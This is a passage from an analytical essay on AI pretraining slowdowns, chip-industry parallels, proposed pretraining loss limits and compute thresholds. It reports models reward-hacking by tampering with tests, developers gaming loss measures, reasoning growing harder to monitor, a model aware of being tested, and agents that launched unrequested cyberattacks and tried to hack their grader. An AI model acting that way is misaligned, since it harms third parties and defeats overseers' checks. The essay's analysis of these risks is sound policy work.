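where $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it has to move for each volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension to 70% and lower the voltage to 70%, the capacitance also falls to 70% and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as fast. It then uses about half as much power, because 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 is about 0.5. It also takes up half as much space, so a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and produces no more heat.

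Around 2005 this stopped working because engineers could hardly lower the voltage any further. Transistors had begun to leak too much current when switched off. At a constant voltage, a smaller and faster transistor uses about as much power as the old one, so fitting twice as many into the same space doubles the heat. Intel's processors had gone from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3,800 in 2004, a 58-fold increase. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6,000 megahertz.

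By 2004, transistors were still shrinking, but smaller ones no longer brought the old gains in speed. This resembles a scaling slowdown in which AI developers meet every loss target but gain less useful ability. Intel responded quickly. It cancelled the planned successor to its Pentium 4 processor in May 2004, and the next year it began selling chips with two processors, or cores, that shared the work.

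Extra cores help only if programmers can divide a task into parts that run at the same time. They were therefore a poor substitute for higher speed in much ordinary software, but they worked well for graphics, scientific computing and, later, neural networks. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations, and Google later designed chips specifically for neural networks. AI companies now train their models on later versions of these chips, so parallel computing, which chipmakers had turned to partly because gains in speed were disappointing, became extremely valuable.

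The rising cost of each new generation of chips drove chipmakers out, not the loss of speed gains itself. Around 2002, roughly two dozen companies could manufacture the most advanced chips. By 2018 only four were still trying: Intel, Samsung, TSMC of Taiwan and GlobalFoundries, an American company that was once the manufacturing arm of the chip designer AMD.

In August 2018 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chip technology, called 7 nanometres. It gave financial reasons, saying that most of its customers wanted more from existing generations and few would pay for the newest one. The company left the race for the most advanced chips, but it moved staff to improving its older processes and kept selling chips made with them. AMD moved its 7-nanometre orders to TSMC.

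The companies that remained spent more. TSMC's capital spending rose from about $10 billion in 2018 to $30 billion in 2021. Much of the increase met growing demand from phones and data centres, so GlobalFoundries' departure can explain only a small part of it. But the departures and the higher spending had a common cause. A new generation cost so much that only a company with a very large share of the market could recover the money, and each departure left more customers for those who stayed. Because spending rose as competitors left, the falling number of competitors did not mean that the race was ending.

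State money has partly reopened advanced chipmaking to competitors. Japan's government has paid much of the cost of Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced chips. SMIC, a state-backed Chinese company, began making 7-nanometre chips despite American export controls. Governments that see AI as a national priority could similarly keep weak AI developers in the race.

As with chips, each new generation of AI models costs more to develop, and the start-ups that stopped training frontier models in 2024 gave reasons much like those of GlobalFoundries. But GlobalFoundries could earn money from older chips for many years, because cars and household appliances don't need the newest ones. An old AI model loses its value much faster when customers can switch to a better one or download a free one, so an AI company that stops improving its models has a weaker business to fall back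 on.

On the other hand, the knowledge needed to run an advanced chip factory is very hard to copy. No newcomer has caught up with TSMC as quickly as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's first reasoning model. A company that drops out of the AI race for a year or two should therefore have a better chance of returning than a chipmaker would, and the number of AI competitors may not fall as far as the number of advanced chipmakers did.

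### Do people give up too early or too late?

Outsiders can't tell whether Pfizer or GlobalFoundries quit at the right time, because they don't know what odds of success the companies gave themselves. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds and can calculate when each participant should stop.

People working alone tend to stop exploring too early. In *Exploration versus exploitation*, Hudja and Woods (2024) had people choose between a safe option and an uncertain one that they could learn about only by trying it. People tried the uncertain option more when it had better odds, as they should, but typically explored less than the theory predicts. In *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, Hudja found the same when groups voted on whether to continue an uncertain reform. The groups gave up even earlier than individuals deciding alone.

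People can hold back further when they are able to learn from others. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, put 100 people into groups of two or three. Each person could take a safe 10 points a second or try a risky option with a 50% chance of being good. A good one paid 2,500 points once every 100 seconds on average, and a bad one paid nothing. Everyone could see what the others did and earned. In some groups the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so people could learn from each other's results. In the other groups, each person's risky option was good or bad independently of the others'.

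Before anyone succeeded, people in pairs spent 59% of their time on the risky option when one person's results were informative about the other's option, compared with 82% when the options were independent. In groups of three, the figures were 54% and 84%. As in the one-route model, people who share results should stop sooner. But they also used the risky option less when their belief in it was still high enough that someone acting alone should have kept trying, which suggests that they were waiting for others to do the costly testing.

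With these payoffs, a person acting alone should stop when their belief that the option is good falls to 0.23, but a pair trying to maximise their joint earnings should continue until it falls to 0.10. Unlike AI companies, the people in this experiment were not competing for a prize, so they lost nothing when someone else succeeded first.

Competition can push people the other way. In another of Hudja's experiments, groups of four competing to make an innovation made more attempts in total than groups of two, and succeeded more often, even though the theory predicted the same chance of success for both. People seemed to give more weight to their own failures than to their rivals'.

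In the earlier one-route example, firms quit after 3.58 firm-years of failure. Suppose three firms each treat a rival's failure as only half as informative as their own. After one year, each firm counts one firm-year for its own failure and half for each rival's, so it acts as if the total were two instead of three. Together the firms would work for 5.37 firm-years before quitting, 50% longer than they should.

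Rivals' failures have even less influence when nobody can see them. In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) had 56 people play two-round contests for a $40 prize. Each attempt cost $6, and there was a 20% chance that success was impossible. In one version, the first to succeed took the whole prize, and each attempt had a 75% chance of success if success was possible.

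Suppose both players fail in the first round. If they see each other's results, each should put the chance that success is possible at only 20%. A second attempt is then worth $3.75, so they should stop, and most did. If the results are secret, a player who has failed should be even less willing to try again, because the rival may already have won, which reduces the value of a second attempt to $2.34. But second attempts were about 43 percentage points more common when the results were secret.

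One possible explanation is that people forgot about the rival they couldn't see. Someone who considered only their own failure would think a second attempt was worth $15 and would try again.

AI companies mostly keep their failed training runs secret, and some of their leaders believe that the winner will take nearly everything. People in this experiment persisted too long under those conditions. The evidence for AI is indirect, since the participants risked only a few dollars and had no investors who could cut off their funding. They also had no second uncertain method to try, so the experiments provide some evidence about how long competitors stick with a doubtful method, but not about whether they look for another when they give it up.

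## Would a pretraining slowdown give safety more time?

People worried about AI's dangers have a reason to welcome disappointing pretraining results. If more capable models arrive later, researchers have longer to work on alignment (getting models to act as people intend), and lawmakers have longer to write rules. The value of the delay depends on how they can use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense to him because models could not yet deceive anyone to a significant degree or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are much better research subjects, and that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

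By that argument, OpenAI's long pause in pretraining came too early to help much. It also gave safety work little extra time, because developers turned to reasoning training and models kept improving.

In late 2026 the leading developers began to debate deliberately slowing pretraining. Their arguments also help show how an unplanned slowdown would affect safety, because in both cases pretraining slows while another route to more capable models stays open.

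### A limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in November 2026, he proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. 机器之心 reports that he prefers loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning.

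The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI's strongest public model has reached that loss, and its best internal model has gone below it.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, list four weaknesses that Pachocki named in his own proposal. Companies can't easily compare their losses, a given loss doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve the comparison problem fairly easily by testing every company's models on the same text.

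They worry more that companies could manipulate the measure. Loss is an average of negative logarithms, so a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has an infinite loss on any text containing one, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but Kaplan describes subtler ones, according to 机器之心. He says a developer could change the final stage of pretraining, or train the model on a slightly different objective, and make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. By contrast, a company that wanted to look weak on tests of finished models would have to sell a worse product or lie.

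Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear, since a company might have good reasons to change its training objective or its tokenizer.

### A push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's most important objection is that a limit on pretraining would redirect the race toward reinforcement learning. Developers would apply much more of it to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might even move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where it wouldn't count toward the limit. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

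He thinks this route may be more dangerous because of how reinforcement learning works. The model practises in environments, which are simulated tasks that are scored automatically. If a programming environment rewards any code that passes the tests, for instance, a model may learn to score well by tampering with the tests. More training then strengthens this behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

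Kaplan supports his view with audit results for four Claude models that went through later training at the same time. An automated audit gave each a score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. According to 机器之心, the scores fell as the pretrained models got larger and stronger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

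Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved well. The comparison suggests that stronger pretrained models respond better to alignment training, but it doesn't test his main prediction, that a small model becomes more misaligned with heavier reinforcement learning. Testing that would require giving the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning.

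OpenAI worries that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become somewhat less readable. Kaplan acknowledges this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He expects better pretraining to benefit monitoring models too. Nobody has published a measurement showing which danger is greater.

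The same argument applies when pretraining slows down on its own, because disappointing results also push developers towards reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, safety researchers would then face models that are less aligned for a given level of ability, and any extra time would have to make up for that.

Larsen and colleagues also consider it plausible, though not certain, that reinforcement learning alone could turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. Those systems could then probably build still smarter ones despite the limit. The group still supports the limit as a first standard that developers could extend to other kinds of training.

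### Progress saved up for later

A limit on loss stops developers from training better models but not from finding better ways to train them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, identifies this as one of Kaplan's two main concerns. Larsen and colleagues describe the result as an overhang of methods that companies have discovered but not used. If someone lifts or breaks the limit, a company can apply all of these methods at once. Until then, the methods could leak or a rival could steal them.

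Suppose, for example, that a limit halts all training of better pretrained models for six months, and that a training run normally takes four. A model that was two months from completion is finished six months late. But if researchers keep improving their methods during the halt, the company can start a new run with all of those improvements on the day the limit ends. Four months later, it has the same model it would have had by then without the limit.

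| Model originally due | Delay if research on methods continues | Delay if that research also stops |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Month 10 | none | 6 months |
| Month 14 | none | 6 months |

If research continues, the limit delays the next models but not the later, more capable ones, which probably most need the extra safety work. Progress also becomes more abrupt. The model due in month 2 arrives in month 8 and the model due in month 10 arrives on time, so the company makes eight months' worth of progress in two months.

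Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the earlier delay does good. Developers might also keep the limit or lift it gradually. Larsen and colleagues would still much prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well, which in the example would delay every model by six months. They note that other ways of slowing down have similar drawbacks. Companies that move chips from research to other work can move them back, and companies that delay releases accumulate capabilities they haven't released.

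An unplanned slowdown creates an overhang only in some cases. If researchers can't find better methods, they have nothing to save up, and later models are delayed too. But if a company has good methods and can't get a large run to work, it accumulates them just as it would under a limit. That seems to have happened at OpenAI, whose loss fell quickly in 2026 after almost three flat years. Even when researchers can't find better methods, companies may keep buying chips, which would speed up progress once somebody finds one.

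### Why a limit is not bad news

Competitors learn nothing from an agreed limit about whether pretraining works. In the earlier example with two routes, one disappointing training run made firms so doubtful of route A that they moved to B, and if B failed too, they quit. If a limit closes route A instead, they still move to B, but they continue to give A a 60% chance of working. Three firms would need about seven months of failure to give up on B, so a six-month limit would end first and they would return to A. A temporary limit is therefore much less likely than bad news to make companies leave or investors lose interest.

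Under Pachocki's plan, developers go further when they can monitor their models well enough, but a natural slowdown ends when someone finds a better method, whether or not anyone has made progress on safety.

On the other hand, if pretraining has really stopped producing worthwhile gains, that slows every company in every country, and none can cheat. An agreed limit slows only those who accept it, and each must trust the others to comply. In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate first, and their governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He acknowledges that checking compliance would be difficult and that some coordination between companies would need government support to be legal.

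Both kinds of slowdown let followers catch up. A company whose models are well short of the limit can keep improving its pretraining while the leaders wait.

### Rules that count training compute

Redirection can also weaken existing laws. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify models that developers must handle with extra care. Caputo argued in 2025 that laws like these rely on large-scale pretraining as a bottleneck where governments can monitor developers and restrict who takes part. If companies can improve their models in other ways, the bottleneck matters less.

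In Epoch AI's illustration of reasoning training, a developer could cut pretraining compute tenfold without losing performance, reducing total training compute to about a ninth. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^26 operations would then take a little over 5 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold, despite being just as capable.

Toby Ord pointed out a different problem in 2025. A rule that counts training operations doesn't count inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer questions. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher on the same mathematics exam with more inference compute, but its legal status under such a rule would be the same at either score.

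Ord also saw some advantages for safety. If the first human-level systems need a lot of computing power to run, companies can run fewer copies of them and their immediate impact will be smaller. Anyone who stole such a model would also need many chips to get much use from it. A shift to inference could therefore make rules on training less effective while slowing the spread of the models those rules are meant to control.

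Compute thresholds had already fallen behind by late 2026. Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations, a count that included reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports him saying that relying on this threshold alone had left a serious incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face outside the rules. But he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms in general, so redirection is only part of the explanation.

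Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would help for a while. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as in the estimates Forethought cites, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of progress. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely with runs below 10^26. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

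International agreements may have the same weakness. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal under which researchers could safely publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need much less computing power than people assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish was talking about most Claude models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may still have used more computing power.

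### Does a closer race make companies less careful?

A leader that is far ahead can delay a release for safety tests and still be first. If a slowdown lets rivals catch up, the leader may fall behind during the same delay. But slower progress also gives rivals fewer chances to get ahead while the leader is testing.

Suppose a leader spends six months testing a model and doesn't improve it meanwhile. One rival makes advances at random times, but at a steady average rate. The table shows the chance that the rival is ahead when testing ends.

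| Situation | Rival's average advances per year | Leader's head start | Chance that the rival gets ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, clear lead | 4 | 2 advances | 32% |
| Slow progress, clear lead | 1 | 2 advances | 1% |
| Slow progress, no lead | 1 | none | 39% |
| Fast progress on a new route, no lead | 4 | none | 86% |

A slowdown makes testing much safer for the leader if its lead survives. If the lead disappears, testing is slightly riskier than before, even though the rival moves at a quarter of the speed. The worst case is that companies redirect their efforts in a way that closes the gap and restores the pace. Something like this may have happened in early 2025, when DeepSeek and others could build good reasoning models cheaply. The example doesn't show whether a company would shorten its tests, since it may fear an accident or a lawsuit more than losing first place.

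Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models firms that weigh profits against the risk of a disaster. Only the leader's advances carry that risk, so a follower can catch up without adding to the danger. Once the firms are level, either one can take the next dangerous step. By closing the gap, a slowdown would give more companies the ability to cause a disaster.

A slowdown could also make stopping more attractive. In the earlier example, another month of development raised profits by 2% and carried a 3% risk of disaster, so a firm preferred to stop if its rival did. If slower progress cuts the gain to 1% and leaves the risk unchanged, the case for stopping is stronger. If firms instead move to a method that still adds 2% a month but is riskier, as Kaplan fears with reinforcement learning, each firm has more reason to want everyone to stop, though that doesn't make it safe to stop alone.

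In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain a stop more easily when they can quickly detect a rival restarting. A large pretraining run may be easier to detect than other kinds of training because it uses thousands of connected chips, usually on one site. Reasoning training consists mostly of running copies of a model, so from the outside it can look much like serving customers. Shifting from pretraining to reasoning training would therefore make a stop harder to verify.

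This is the best argument for Amodei's first step, which is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, including in its reinforcement learning. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and by December 机器之心 reported that OpenAI had too. In Deck and Kimbrough's experiment, secrecy also made people persist, but the experiment had no safety risk, so it is only indirect evidence about how companies would behave.

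### Why AI leaders asked for slower development

The chief executives who called for a slowdown in 2026 were not pessimistic about the technology. Amodei gave two reasons in September. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to control it. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that were unrequested and unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

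Leaders of some of the other largest AI companies supported the call within two days, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put the effort into alignment research and protecting its models from theft.

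None of them proposed to leave the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants laws that require testing, outside evaluators and speed limits that prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A company that had lost faith in AI would have little reason to ask for such laws, because it could stop spending on AI and let its rivals waste their money.

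A sceptic can explain the same events by business interests. Amodei writes that coordination would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a leading company would want. The companies would also play a large part in designing the limits. The Rupture Brief points out that each would measure its loss on its own private code, and that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier or government overseer. A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting The New York Times, notes that his September essay appeared days after an employee resigned over safety concerns.

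Anthropic also gave up fairly little by delaying six weeks, because it already had an internal model that scored about seven points higher than its best public one and could sell that while it waited. The announced delay covered pretraining, so Kaplan's own objection applies to it. Anthropic could move some of the effort to reinforcement learning unless it held that back too.

Some of the companies' other actions are harder to explain by self-interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave competitors information they had kept secret for years. McCandlish expects the lower compute threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and has more models between the old threshold and the new one. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but it has not said how large.
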